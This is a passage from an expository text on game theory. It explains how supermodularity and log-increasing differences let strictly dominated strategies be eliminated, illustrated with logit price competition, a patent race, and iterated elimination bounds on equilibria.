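The lemma doesn't need single crossing for every pair of strategies, because it only compares lower strategies with b, a best response to zero. Sobel (2019), in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games*, proves it under interval dominance. At the zero profile, b's payoff is at least as high as that of every strategy between x and b, so interval dominance requires b to remain better than x at higher profiles. In the example of the firm choosing capacity, single crossing failed for plants of sizes 6 and 20. That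 failure doesn't affect the lemma, because the best plant for a demand of 10 has size 10, and it does better than the plant of size 6 in both states. Sobel calls this extension of Milgrom and Roberts's result small and knows of no economic application in which it gives a new insight.

### Tied best responses

If several strategies are best responses to the zero profile, the lemma removes every strategy below the smallest of them. It cannot remove the best responses themselves, because no strategy does strictly better against the zero profile. The same proof shows that any strategy that lies between two of these best responses but is not a best response itself is strictly dominated by the higher of the two.

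Sobel gives a supermodular game in which a tie matters. One player has strategies 0, 1 and 2, and the opponent chooses low or high. The first player's payoffs are:

| Own strategy | Opponent plays low | Opponent plays high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

Strategies 0 and 1 tie against the low strategy, so the smallest best response to zero is 0 and the lemma eliminates no strategies. But strategy 1 weakly dominates strategy 0 because it does better when the opponent plays high. More generally, the largest best response to the zero profile does at least as well as every lower strategy against every profile.

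Whether players delete weakly or only strictly dominated strategies affects which equilibria remain. The opponent gains −1, 1 or 3 from playing high instead of low when the first player chooses 0, 1 or 2, respectively. The game has two pure equilibria: (0, low), which gives each player 1, and (2, high), which gives each player 3. If the players discard strategy 0 because it is weakly dominated, the opponent prefers to play high and only (2, high) remains. Deleting strictly dominated strategies never removes an equilibrium, so both remain in that case.

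### Strategies with several components

When strategies have several components, some strategies are neither above nor below b. Let a trader choose hours h and advertising a against a rival's effort y, with payoff

h(1 + y) + a + ha/2 − h²/2 − a²/2.

Against an idle rival, the best plan is b = (2, 2), with two hours and two units of advertising. The plan x = (4, 1) has more hours than b and less advertising. It is a mistake, but b does not dominate it:

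| Plan (hours, advertising) | Rival's effort 0 | Rival's effort 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | −1.5 | 14.5 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 10 |
| (4, 2) | 0 | 16 |

The long hours in x are worthwhile when the rival is active, so the trader should keep them and raise only the advertising. This gives the plan (4, 2), the join of x and b, whose payoff is 1.5 higher than that of x whatever the rival does.

The general lemma states that if x is not at least as high as b in every component, the join x ∨ b strictly dominates x. Yildiz, in *Supermodularity*, a set of lecture slides based on Milgrom's own lectures, fits the proof on one line. Written out in full, it is

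u(x ∨ b, y) − u(x, y) ≥ u(x ∨ b, 0) − u(x, 0) ≥ u(b, 0) − u(x ∧ b, 0) > 0.

The first inequality holds by increasing differences, since x ∨ b is at least as high as x. The second follows from supermodularity in the player's own strategy. The last holds because the meet x ∧ b is lower than b, the smallest best response to zero, so it cannot be a best response to zero. In the example, the meet is (2, 1), which gives a payoff of 1.5 against an idle rival. Moving to b adds one unit of advertising and raises the payoff by 0.5. Adding that unit to a plan with four hours raises the payoff by 1.5, because longer hours make advertising more valuable.

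Every plan that survives the first round therefore has at least two hours and at least two units of advertising. A trader cannot make up for too little of one by doing more of the other.

Supermodularity also ensures that b exists when there are infinitely many strategies. Milgrom and Roberts credit Michihiro Kandori with an example in which a player has no best response. The strategy set contains (0, 0), (1, 1) and every pair of positive numbers that add up to 1. It is a complete lattice, and the payoff is the first number minus the second. This payoff approaches 1 as the pair approaches (1, 0), but (1, 0) is not in the set, so no strategy achieves the highest payoff. The payoff is bounded and satisfies Milgrom and Roberts's continuity condition, but it is not supermodular. They prove that adding supermodularity guarantees a smallest and a largest best response.

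### Removing strategies from above

A symmetric lemma rules out high strategies. Let B be a player's largest best response when every opponent plays their highest strategy. If strategies are single numbers, B strictly dominates any x above it. Moving down from x to B raises the player's payoff against the highest profile, and by increasing differences it raises the payoff at least as much against any lower profile. If strategies have several components, the meet of x and B dominates any x that exceeds B in at least one component.

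In the two-player effort game, the best response to 4 is 3. Moving from 3.5 to 3 gains 1.125 − 0.25xⱼ, which is smallest, at 0.125, when the other player chooses 4. One round of elimination therefore leaves only the efforts from 1 to 3. None of these is dominated, because each is the best response to some effort between 0 and 4.

In general, b and B are the lowest and highest undominated strategies, but some strategies between them may also be dominated. For example, the trader described earlier must pay 2 to open for business and can choose any effort up to 2. Staying closed is the best response to an idle partner, and effort 2 is the best response to a partner at 2, so the lemma and its mirror image remove nothing. But an effort of 0.3 loses at least 0.29 whatever the partner does, so staying closed strictly dominates it.

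Milgrom and Roberts state the lemma for opponents confined between any two profiles, with the lower one replacing 0 and the higher one replacing the top profile. This lets them apply it again after each round of elimination.

### When best responses rise but low strategies survive

The lemma assumes something about payoffs. It would be convenient if rising best responses were enough, since they are often easier to observe or compute. The following payoffs show that they are not:

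| Own strategy | Opponent plays low | Opponent plays high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |

The best response rises from 1 to 2 when the opponent moves from low to high. Strategy 0 is below both, yet nothing dominates it. It yields 9 against both low and high, while strategy 1 yields less against high and strategy 2 yields less against low. A mixture of 1 and 2 cannot average more than 9 against both, because its two averages add up to 10. Strategy 0 is optimal as long as the probability of high is between 10 and 90 percent. At 50 percent, for example, it yields 9, while each of the others averages 5.

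Single crossing fails for strategies 0 and 1. Strategy 1's payoff is 1 higher than strategy 0's when the opponent plays low and 9 lower when the opponent plays high. This reversal doesn't show in the best responses from the full menu, because strategy 2 becomes the best response when the opponent plays high. From the menu {0, 1}, the player would choose 1 against low and 0 against high, so the choice falls as the opponent's strategy rises, and the two-option proof fails. Interval dominance also fails, since no strategy lies between 0 and 1.

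The problem extends to the whole game. If this player faces the opponent from Sobel's example, who prefers low against strategy 0 and high against strategies 1 and 2, both players have unique best responses that never fall as the other's strategy rises. The only pure equilibrium is (2, high), and players who keep best responding to each other's last move reach it from any starting point. But no strategy is dominated, and all of them are rationalizable. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the first player plays 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each and the opponent plays high with probability 1/10.

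Either of two further assumptions would rule this out. The first is that payoffs have a single peak, so that against any profile, a player's payoff rises strictly until it reaches the best response. If best responses never fall as opponents' strategies rise, the peak is always at b or higher, so b always gives a higher payoff than any x below it and strictly dominates x. The example violates the single-peak assumption because the payoffs against high are 9, 0 and 10, which fall before they rise. *Rationalizability, dominance solutions, nice games* discusses a class of games, defined by Hervé Moulin in 1984, in which repeated strict dominance removes the same strategies as a test that considers only best responses to pure profiles. The class is narrow because each strategy set must be a closed and bounded interval of numbers, and every best response must be unique.

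The other assumption is that best responses rise with beliefs as well as with known profiles. In the example, the best response falls from 1 to 0 when the player goes from being certain of low to thinking low and high equally likely. If best responses never fell as beliefs rose, no strategy below b would be a best response to any belief, since every belief is at least as high as certainty about the zero profile. In a finite game, a strategy that is not a best response to any belief is strictly dominated, though possibly only by a mixed strategy.

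### Should rising best responses define complementarity?

Many economists nonetheless define strategic complementarities by best responses. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, argues that conditions on payoffs are only a means of making best responses rise, and that most of the theory's results depend on the rise itself. His definition therefore requires only that strategy profiles can be ordered so that they form a lattice and best responses rise.

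Payoff conditions can also be too demanding. Feng and Sabarwal (2020), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2x2 Games*, study games in which players choose between two actions in each of two stages. They find that the games whose payoffs satisfy quasisupermodularity and single crossing have measure zero, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never satisfy both conditions. They too define strategic complements by increasing best responses.

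Echenique then asks which games meet his definition for some choice of order. In a finite game with unique best responses, the answer depends on the pure equilibria:

- If there is exactly one, the game qualifies if and only if players who keep responding to each other's last move never return to a profile they have left.
- If there are two or more, the game always qualifies.

Matching pennies does not qualify. One player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so their best responses cycle. Almost every game with two players and two strategies each qualifies if it has a pure equilibrium. Some zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, also qualify.

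To prove the result for several equilibria, we place one equilibrium at the bottom of the order and another at the top, and leave all other profiles incomparable with one another. Any two comparable profiles then include the bottom or the top one. The bottom and top profiles are their own best responses, so moving to a higher profile never lowers the best response.

Echenique takes this as a negative result. With his order, play lies between the smallest and largest equilibria in any game with several equilibria, but only because those two equilibria are the lowest and highest of all profiles. The order also ranks whole profiles and may not rank each player's strategies separately. If it doesn't, no strategy counts as "below b", so the dominance lemma cannot be stated.

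More results hold if the analyst ranks each player's strategies in advance. Vives and Vravosinos remark that the main results on supermodular games "often" hold when only the smallest and largest best responses rise with opponents' strategies. In a finite game, this condition guarantees that a smallest and a largest pure equilibrium exist, and that repeated best responses climb from the lowest profile to the smallest equilibrium. It also confines point-rationalizable strategies to the range between those equilibria. Point rationalizability, which van Sloun uses, is a version of rationalizability in which each player is certain of a single choice by each opponent. In the game with payoffs of 9 and 10, only (2, high) is point-rationalizable.

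Rising best responses do not guarantee the same bounds on undominated strategies, on rationalizable strategies under uncertain beliefs, or on mixed equilibria, and that game violates all three bounds.

More of the results can fail in infinite games, because Echenique's order need not respect limits. Suppose the best response to each point of a disk is that point rotated about the centre by an irrational fraction of a full turn. The centre is the only equilibrium and no other point returns to itself, so best responses are increasing under some order. But play that starts away from the centre circles it forever at the same distance.

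## Why is it enough that log payoffs have increasing differences?

Proving that low strategies are dominated requires more than rising best responses but less than increasing differences. It is enough that b, the smallest best response to the zero profile, still gives a higher payoff than each lower strategy as opponents move up. A condition on the ratio of the two payoffs ensures this as well as a condition on their difference does.

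Suppose all payoffs are positive. A payoff has log-increasing differences if, whenever x′ ≥ x and y′ ≥ y,

u(x′, y′) / u(x, y′) ≥ u(x′, y) / u(x, y).

The logarithm of a ratio is the difference of the logarithms, so this is equivalent to ln u having increasing differences. When strategies are single numbers, the proof of the lemma again takes two steps. Let x be any strategy below b.

1. u(b, 0) / u(x, 0) > 1, because b is the smallest best response to the zero profile.
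2. u(b, y) / u(x, y) ≥ u(b, 0) / u(x, 0), by log-increasing differences.

The ratio therefore exceeds 1 at every profile y, which means that b strictly dominates x.

### Why a result about logarithms applies to the original game

We can also prove this by replacing every payoff with its logarithm and applying the earlier lemma to the new game. Logarithms preserve rankings, so b is still the smallest best response to the zero profile. By the lemma, ln u(b, y) > ln u(x, y) for every y, so u(b, y) > u(x, y). The conclusion carries back to the original game because dominance by a pure strategy depends only on which of two payoffs is larger at each profile.

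Any other strictly increasing transformation would also work, since the proofs in Milgrom and Roberts depend only on the ranking of payoffs. The transformation may vary with the opponents' profile, because the proof uses no comparisons of payoffs across profiles once it has established dominance. For example, dividing all of a player's payoffs at one profile by 7 and those at another by 100 leaves the same strategies dominated.

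This freedom helps with fixed costs. If two prices earn a firm 5 and 10 before a fixed cost of 4, the ratio of the higher profit to the lower is 2 before the cost and 6 after it. Since the cost doesn't change how the prices rank, an analyst can add it back before checking for log-increasing differences, as long as the firm pays it whatever price it charges.

Dominance by a mixed strategy does depend on the payoff scale. In the earlier example, a coin toss between payoffs of 10 and 0 dominated a safe payoff of 4. If we replace payoffs with their square roots, the coin toss averages about 1.58 and the safe strategy yields 2, so the coin toss no longer dominates. The logarithm argument therefore relies on Milgrom and Roberts's choice to consider only dominance by pure strategies.

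Taking logarithms of profit has the same effect as making the firm's owner risk-averse. An owner who maximises average log profit turns down some gambles that an owner who maximises average profit would accept, so the game with log payoffs can have different mixed equilibria from the original game. But both games have the same serially undominated strategies, and the same bounds apply to both.

### Two firms with logit demand

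In the logit model of demand, each customer's value for a product includes a random personal component, and the customer buys the product with the greatest value net of price. Suppose two firms sell equally good products at zero cost, and every customer buys from one of them. With price sensitivity set to 1, a firm that charges p while its rival charges q has a market share of

s = 1 / (1 + e^(p−q)).

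Two firms that charge the same price each get half the market, and a firm that charges 1 more than its rival gets 27 percent. A firm's profit per customer in the market is its price times its share, u(p, q) = p / (1 + e^(p−q)).

The logarithm of this profit is ln p − ln(1 + e^(p−q)), and its derivative with respect to p is 1/p − (1 − s). Only s depends on the rival's price q, so the cross-partial is the derivative of s with respect to q, which is s(1 − s). This is always positive, so log profit has increasing differences.

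The best response sets the derivative to zero, which gives p = 1 + e^(q−p). If the rival charges nothing, then p = 1 + e^(−p), so p is about 1.28. The table compares that price with a price of 1.

| Rival's price | Profit at price 1 | Profit at price 1.28 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.278 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.551 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.860 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.953 | 1.200 | 1.26 |

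The ratio is smallest when the rival charges nothing, and it approaches 1.28 as the rival's price rises and both shares approach 100 percent. A price of 1.28 therefore strictly dominates a price of 1, and the same argument rules out every other positive price below 1.28. Log profit is undefined at a price of zero, but that price is also dominated because it earns nothing and any positive price earns something.

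Profit itself does not have increasing differences. When the rival raises its price from 0 to 1, the profit from charging 3 rises from 0.142 to 0.358, and the profit from charging 5 rises from 0.033 to 0.090. The gain from charging 5 instead of 3 therefore falls from −0.109 to −0.268. But the profit from charging 5 rises from 23.5 percent to 25.1 percent of the profit from charging 3.

### How the two conditions are related

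Neither condition implies the other. For smooth positive payoffs, the link between them is

∂²u/∂x∂y = u · ∂²(ln u)/∂x∂y + (∂u/∂x)(∂u/∂y)/u.

If the payoff increases in both arguments or decreases in both, the last term is nonnegative, so increasing differences in the log payoff imply increasing differences in the payoff itself. For example, suppose the payoff rises with both strategies, and a player doubles it by switching to a higher strategy. When opponents move up, the same switch still multiplies the payoff by at least 2, and it starts from a larger payoff, so the absolute gain is larger.

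If the payoff rises in one argument and falls in the other, the last term is zero or negative, and the implication reverses: increasing differences imply log-increasing differences. They don't in general, as the payoff 1 + x + y shows. Going from x = 0 to x = 1 always adds 1, but it multiplies the payoff by 2 when y = 0 and only by 1.5 when y = 1. The lemma applies to this payoff because it has increasing differences, and to the logit profit because it has log-increasing differences. Both conditions imply single crossing. As y rises, increasing differences keep a positive difference positive, and log-increasing differences keep a ratio above 1 from falling to 1 or below.

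The formula also shows that in the logit game, profit can fail to have increasing differences only where a firm's own price is above its best response. A firm's profit always rises with its rival's price, and it rises with the firm's own price up to the best response and falls beyond it. Since the best response is never below 1.28, profit has increasing differences for all own prices from 0 to 1.28, and the first elimination of low prices would work without logarithms.

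Logarithms matter when we remove high prices. Suppose neither firm may charge more than 5. Against a rival charging 5, the best response is about 3.93, which earns 2.93, while a price of 5 earns 2.50. As the rival's price drops to zero, the difference between these profits shrinks from 0.43 to 0.04, whereas increasing differences would require it to stay the same or grow. But the ratio of the lower price's profit to the higher price's grows from 1.17 to 2.27. The ratio argument, with its directions reversed, then shows that 3.93 strictly dominates every price above it.

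### The economic meaning for price competition

Let a firm have a constant unit cost c and face demand D(p, q), where p is its own price and q now stands for all its rivals' prices. Its log profit is ln(p − c) + ln D(p, q). The first term does not involve the rivals' prices, so whether log profit has increasing differences depends only on demand. The elasticity of demand is −p times the derivative of ln D with respect to p, so log profit has increasing differences exactly when this elasticity never rises as a rival raises its price.

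In the logit duopoly, the elasticity is p(1 − s). At a price of 1.28 against a rival that charges nothing, it equals 1, so a 1 percent price rise loses 1 percent of sales. If the rival charges 2, the elasticity drops to 0.42, and the same rise loses only 0.42 percent of sales. Raising the price is therefore more attractive, even though each lost customer costs the firm as much revenue as before.

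Milgrom and Roberts show that the condition holds for linear, logit and constant-elasticity-of-substitution demand, and for translog demand under restrictions on the coefficients. They describe linear demand as the only commonly studied system that gives increasing differences in profit itself. *Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) uses the same condition for monopolistic competition, where each of many small firms responds to the average price in the market.

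The condition can fail when a rival's price rise brings in customers who are unusually sensitive to price. Suppose a firm with no costs has 10 loyal customers, who will pay up to 2, while another 30 customers buy from whichever firm is cheaper. If the rival charges 0.5, the firm sells only to its loyal customers, so it earns 10 at a price of 1 and 20 at a price of 2. If the rival charges 1.5, a price of 1 attracts all 40 customers and earns 40, while a price of 2 still earns 20. The ratio of profit at the higher price to profit at the lower price falls from 2 to 0.5, and the firm now prefers the lower of the two.

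A firm with several products chooses several prices, so the general lemma also requires its log profit to be supermodular in those prices. This means that for any two of the firm's strategies, the product of the payoffs at their join and meet must be at least the product of the payoffs at the strategies themselves. *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* (Morrow and Skerlos, 2010) extends a result by Sandor that the logit profits of such firms are not supermodular, even at prices arbitrarily close to equilibrium.

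Taking logs doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a firm sells two equally good products at zero cost against a rival product priced at zero. With both of its prices at 2, the firm earns 0.426 per customer in the market. Raising one price to 3 reduces this to 0.354, and raising the other as well reduces it to 0.272. The second rise cuts profit by more than the first, both in absolute terms and as a percentage (23 percent against 17 percent), so the two prices are not complements in either profit or log profit. When the firm raises one price, some of the customers who leave that product switch to its other one. Fewer switch when the other product costs 3 instead of 2, and the firm recovers less revenue from them.

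The lemma therefore gives no guarantee for multi-product firms with logit demand. Morrow and Skerlos instead use fixed-point equations for the prices, and a separate proof that each firm has unique profit-maximising prices, to prove that an equilibrium exists.

### The patent race

A race to invent something first gives a different reason for using ratios. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, models firms that choose at every moment how fast to acquire knowledge. A firm that has accumulated knowledge z has succeeded with probability 1 − e^(−λz), where λ measures how productive knowledge is. Until one firm succeeds, research at rate μ costs μ²/2 per unit of time, before discounting. The first firm to succeed receives a prize, and the others receive a smaller prize for imitating it, or nothing if patent protection is perfect.

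Milgrom and Roberts report that Reinganum's 1981 version of the race is not supermodular but becomes so when logarithms replace payoffs. A simpler race shows how this can happen. Let two firms choose constant success rates x and y, with no end date. A firm's research costs x²/2 per period until someone succeeds, the winner receives 10, the loser receives nothing, and the discount rate is 1. The race is still undecided at time t with probability e^(−(x+y)t), so the firm's expected payoff is the integral of e^(−t)e^(−(x+y)t)(10x − x²/2) over all t ≥ 0:

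u(x, y) = (10x − x²/2) / (1 + x + y).

The numerator depends only on the firm's own rate, so the cross-partial of ln u comes from the denominator. It equals 1/(1 + x + y)², which is positive wherever the payoff is positive.

| Rival's rate | Payoff at rate 1 | Payoff at rate 2 | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 6.00 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 2.57 | 0.99 | 1.62 |

A faster rival makes the firm less likely to win, so the firm gains less in absolute terms from doubling its own rate. But the slower strategy loses a larger proportion of its value, so the ratio of the faster strategy's payoff to the slower one's rises. The best response to an inactive rival is √21 − 1, or about 3.58, and that rate strictly dominates every lower one.

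This result depends on perfect patent protection. If the loser receives 8 for imitating the winner, the numerator becomes 10x + 8y − x²/2. The best response to an inactive rival is still 3.58, but the best response to a rival at rate 4 is now 2.81, compared with 6.18 when the loser receives nothing. Log-increasing differences therefore fail, and some rates between 2.81 and 3.58 are no longer mistakes. Similarly, Reinganum finds in the full model that more rivals lead each firm to do more research under perfect protection, but may lead it to do less when imitation pays.

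### When payoffs are zero

A payoff of zero has no logarithm, and how this affects the lemma depends on whose choice makes the payoff zero. A zero price was harmless in the logit game because the firm's own choice made its profit zero. But if an opponent's lowest strategy makes a player's payoff zero whatever the player does, the lemma may not remove any strategies.

Suppose two players choose efforts between 0 and 3, and player i receives xᵢ · xⱼ · e^(−xᵢ). When xⱼ is positive, the ratio of player i's payoffs at any two positive efforts doesn't depend on xⱼ, so log payoffs have increasing differences. Player i's best response is then always 1, which earns 1.36 times as much as an effort of 2 whether the other player chooses 0.01 or 3.

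Against zero effort, however, every strategy earns zero, so the smallest best response to the zero profile is 0 and there is no lower strategy to remove. Effort 1 earns more than any other effort when the opponent's effort is positive but ties when it is zero, so it dominates the others only weakly. The game has two pure equilibria, both players at 0 and both at 1. If the lowest available effort were 0.01 instead of 0, one round of strict elimination would leave only effort 1.

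Writing the condition with products instead of ratios avoids dividing by zero:

u(x′, y′) · u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) · u(x, y′).

But the lemma still fails with this version. When y is zero, both sides of the inequality are zero, so it holds whatever the payoffs at y′ are. Single crossing fails here because effort 2 ties with effort 1 against an idle opponent and earns less against an active one.

Price competition has the same problem if the cheapest firm takes the whole market. When a rival with the same unit cost prices at cost, a firm earns zero whether it matches that price or charges more. Every price it may charge is then a best response, so the lemma removes none. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that iterated elimination leads to a unique equilibrium under linear and logit demand, and shows that it does not under this all-or-nothing demand.

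### Uncertainty about opponents' choices

In the logit game, a dominated price is not a best response to any belief about the rival's price, even though players care about average profit, not average log profit. The bounds from eliminating dominated prices therefore still cover mixed equilibria, correlated equilibria and rationalizable strategies when only the log payoffs have increasing differences.

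Log-increasing differences do not guarantee that best responses rise with beliefs, however. An average is a sum, and adding payoffs can destroy the condition on ratios. Suppose a player faces two opponents, each of whom chooses low or high:

| Own strategy | Both low | Only second high | Only first high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| High | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The ratio of the high strategy's payoff to the low strategy's is 1/2 when the second opponent plays low and 2 when the second opponent plays high, whatever the first opponent does. The ratio never falls when either opponent switches from low to high, so log payoffs have increasing differences.

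Now suppose the second opponent chooses by tossing a coin. If the first opponent plays low, the player's average payoff is 10 from the low strategy and 12.5 from the high one. If the first opponent plays high, the averages are 25 and 20. The player's best response therefore falls from high to low when the first opponent switches from low to high, even though it never falls when the player knows the opponents' choices. This happens because the switch quadruples the player's payoffs in the case where low is better and leaves them unchanged in the other case, so the first case counts for more in the average.

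Increasing differences would rule this out because sums preserve them. *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (Athey, 2001) notes that sums of supermodular functions are supermodular and products of log-supermodular functions are log-supermodular.

### Private costs

The same problem arises without a coin toss if the second opponent's choice depends on private information, such as a firm's production cost. This information is called the player's type. A strategy then specifies an action for each type, and each player averages its payoff over the other players' types.

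Athey shows that a stronger version of the ratio condition guarantees a pure-strategy equilibrium. It requires the payoff to be log-supermodular in all actions and types together, so the opponents' actions must also complement one another in the player's payoff. The table violates this requirement. When the player plays low and the second opponent switches from low to high, the payoff stays at 10 if the first opponent plays low but falls from 40 to 10 if the first opponent plays high.

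The types must also be affiliated, which means that their joint probability density is log-supermodular. Roughly, a high type for one player makes high types for the others more likely. Independent types also satisfy this condition.

Athey considers a player whose opponents all choose higher actions when they have higher types. The player's payoff multiplied by the density is then log-supermodular, because both factors are. Averaging over the opponents' types preserves this property because it holds jointly in those types and the player's own action and type. The player's expected payoff is therefore log-supermodular in the player's own action and type, so some best response rises with type. With suitable continuity and a type distribution that gives no single type positive probability, Athey proves that an equilibrium exists in which no player's action falls as their type rises.

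Logit pricing with private costs meets these conditions if the costs are affiliated. For a firm with cost t and price p, the cross-partial of ln(p − t) is 1/(p − t)², so higher costs favour higher prices. With three firms, the cross-partial of the first firm's log demand in the other two firms' prices is the product of those firms' market shares, which is also positive.

This result establishes that an equilibrium exists, but it does not bound all undominated strategies. For games with private information, Vives describes conditions that guarantee a smallest and a largest equilibrium, with every other equilibrium between them. The conditions require each player's payoff itself, not its logarithm, to be supermodular in the player's own action and to have increasing differences between that action and both the opponents' actions and the types. They also require a player's beliefs about others'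 types to rise with the player's own type.

When firms have private costs and only log-increasing differences, the first round of elimination still works because a firm needs to know only its own cost and the lowest possible rival prices. After that round, a rival's lowest surviving price depends on the rival's cost, which the firm does not know. The firm can safely assume the lowest price that any type of rival would charge, but this gives a looser bound. To use the whole distribution of rivals' prices, it would have to compare average profits, and log-increasing differences no longer guarantee that the comparison keeps its sign.

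## How far does repeated elimination go?

Suppose again that two players choose efforts between 0 and 4 and player i receives xᵢ(1 + xⱼ/2) − xᵢ²/2. One round of elimination leaves the efforts from 1 to 3. If each player knows that the other has ruled out the rest, neither has to consider the other choosing less than 1 or more than 3. The best response to 1 is 1.5, so the lemma applies again with 1 as the lowest profile, and 1.5 strictly dominates every lower effort. Similarly, the best response to 3 is 2.5, which dominates every higher effort. Further rounds raise the lower bound to 1.75 and then 1.875, and reduce the upper bound to 2.25 and then 2.125. Both bounds approach 2, the only effort that is a best response to itself.

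### The floor and the ceiling

For any profile y, let b(y) be the profile in which every player chooses their smallest best response to y, and let B(y) be the profile in which every player chooses their largest. The first floor, a₀, is the lowest profile, and each later floor is aₖ₊₁ = b(aₖ). The first ceiling, c₀, is the highest profile, and each later ceiling is cₖ₊₁ = B(cₖ).

The floors never fall. The second floor a₁ is at least as high as a₀, because nothing is lower than a₀. A player's smallest best response never falls when the others' strategies rise, so a₂ = b(a₁) is at least as high as b(a₀) = a₁, and so on. By the same argument, the ceilings never rise. Since strategy sets are complete lattices, the floors have a least upper bound a\* and the ceilings have a greatest lower bound c\*.

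In a supermodular game, each player has a smallest and a largest serially undominated strategy (Milgrom and Roberts, Theorem 5). The profile of smallest strategies, a\*, and the profile of largest strategies, c\*, are both pure Nash equilibria. The proof has four steps.

1. After k rounds, every surviving strategy lies between the floor aₖ and the ceiling cₖ. This is true before the first round. If it is true after k rounds, the lemma gives every strategy outside the range from aₖ₊₁ to cₖ₊₁ an alternative that does strictly better against every profile between aₖ and cₖ. All surviving profiles are in that range, so the next round removes the strategy.
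2. The profile a\* is an equilibrium. Let sₖ be one player's strategy in aₖ, and s\* that player's strategy in a\*. Since sₖ₊₁ is a best response to aₖ, every alternative x satisfies u(x, aₖ) ≤ u(sₖ₊₁, aₖ). If payoffs are continuous, both sides converge as k grows, which gives u(x, a\*) ≤ u(s\*, a\*).
3. The strategies in a\* survive every round, because each is a best response to the others. By step 1, no lower strategy survives every round.
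4. Every other pure equilibrium survives for the same reason, so none of its strategies can be below those in a\*. This makes a\* the smallest pure equilibrium.

The same argument from above shows that c\* is the largest pure equilibrium.

Step 2 assumed that payoffs are continuous in all strategies together. Milgrom and Roberts assume less: continuity in the opponents' strategies, and no downward jump at the limit in the player's own. Increasing differences make up for this. For any m ≥ k, they imply

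u(sₘ₊₁, aₘ) ≤ u(s\*, aₘ) − u(s\*, aₖ) + u(sₘ₊₁, aₖ).

As m grows with k fixed, the first term on the right approaches u(s\*, a\*). The last term approaches at most u(s\*, aₖ), which the middle term cancels. The left side therefore cannot stay above u(s\*, a\*), so the conclusion of step 2 still holds.

Every supermodular game therefore has a pure equilibrium, and a game with exactly one pure equilibrium is dominance solvable. If the game is symmetric, all players have the same floor and ceiling in every round, so the smallest and largest equilibria are also symmetric.

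### Five rounds of the logit duopoly

In the logit game, if a firm has no costs and its rival charges q, its best response p solves p = 1 + e^(q−p). The theorem applies because log profit has increasing differences. Suppose neither firm may charge more than 5.

| Round | Lowest surviving price | Highest surviving price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
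| 4 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.18 |

Both columns converge to 2, the only equilibrium price. Near that price, a firm's best response rises by about half as much as its rival's price, so each round roughly halves the remaining distance to 2. After ten rounds, the surviving prices lie between 1.999 and 2.006. Every price other than 2 is eventually eliminated, but no finite number of rounds eliminates them all.

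In a game with finitely many strategies, the floor must eventually stop rising. If the strategies of all players together have d components with N levels each, the floor reaches the smallest equilibrium in at most (N − 1)d steps, because every step before then raises at least one component by at least one level. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, use this argument for any nondecreasing function on such a grid. If two firms set prices from 0 to 5 in whole cents, then N = 501 and d = 2, so the limit is 1,000 steps.

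Some games come close to the limit, because best responses can climb one level at a time. No method avoids this difficulty in general. Etessami and colleagues show that if a compact program computes the best responses, finding the smallest or largest equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding any one equilibrium can be much faster. In a two-player game where one player's strategy is a single number, a form of binary search takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of N. But if there are several equilibria, the search may stop at one between the smallest and largest, which gives no bound on the others.

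### Bounds for mixed, correlated and rationalizable play

The theorem also bounds play that is not a pure equilibrium. Strategies used in a mixed or correlated equilibrium are best responses to beliefs about one another, and so are rationalizable strategies. No round of elimination can be the first to remove any of them, so they all lie between a\* and c\*.

No tighter bounds are possible for any of these concepts, because a\* and c\* are themselves pure equilibria. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed and a correlated equilibrium, and its strategies are rationalizable. The smallest and largest strategies are therefore the same under all of these concepts.

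The strategies between the bounds can differ, however. For the traders who must pay 2 to open for business, a positive effort x of up to 2 yields 2x + 2xy − x² − 2 against effort y. The game has two pure equilibria, one with both traders closed and one with both at effort 2, so elimination never moves either bound. But effort 1 yields (1 − x)(1 − x + 2y) more than any positive effort x below 1. The first round therefore removes every effort strictly between 0 and 1, and elimination by pure strategies then stops.

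Rationalizability excludes more efforts. If a trader expects the other's effort to average m, the best response is to stay closed when m is below 0.41 and otherwise to choose 1 + m, up to the maximum of 2, so no belief makes an effort between 1 and 1.41 optimal. An effort of 1.2, for example, yields 2.4y − 1.04. Staying closed with probability 0.14 and otherwise choosing 1.41 yields about 2.43y − 1.01 on average, which is higher for every y.

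This game also has a mixed equilibrium in which each trader stays closed 71 percent of the time and otherwise chooses 1.41. In one of its correlated equilibria, the traders watch the same coin toss, and both choose 2 on heads and stay closed on tails. Both equilibria lie within the bounds of 0 and 2, but those are also a trader's lowest and highest possible choices. As Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge, the theorem is of little help when the bounds are this wide.

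Even when the bounds are far apart, a change that makes higher strategies more attractive never lowers them. Suppose each player's payoff has increasing differences in their own strategy and a parameter. When the parameter increases, every best response rises or stays the same, so each floor and ceiling in the two sequences does too, and so do their limits. In the logit game, raising one firm's unit cost from 0 to 1 raises its equilibrium price from 2 to 2.72 and its rival's from 2 to 2.39, though the rival's costs are unchanged.

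If every player benefits when the others raise their strategies, as firms do when rivals raise their prices, the largest equilibrium gives every player the highest payoff of any equilibrium, and the smallest gives the lowest.

### Removing the price cap

Milgrom and Roberts cap prices in their version of the logit game. Without a cap, elimination from below still raises the lowest remaining price towards 2. But elimination from above has no highest price to start from, and no price above 2 is ever eliminated.

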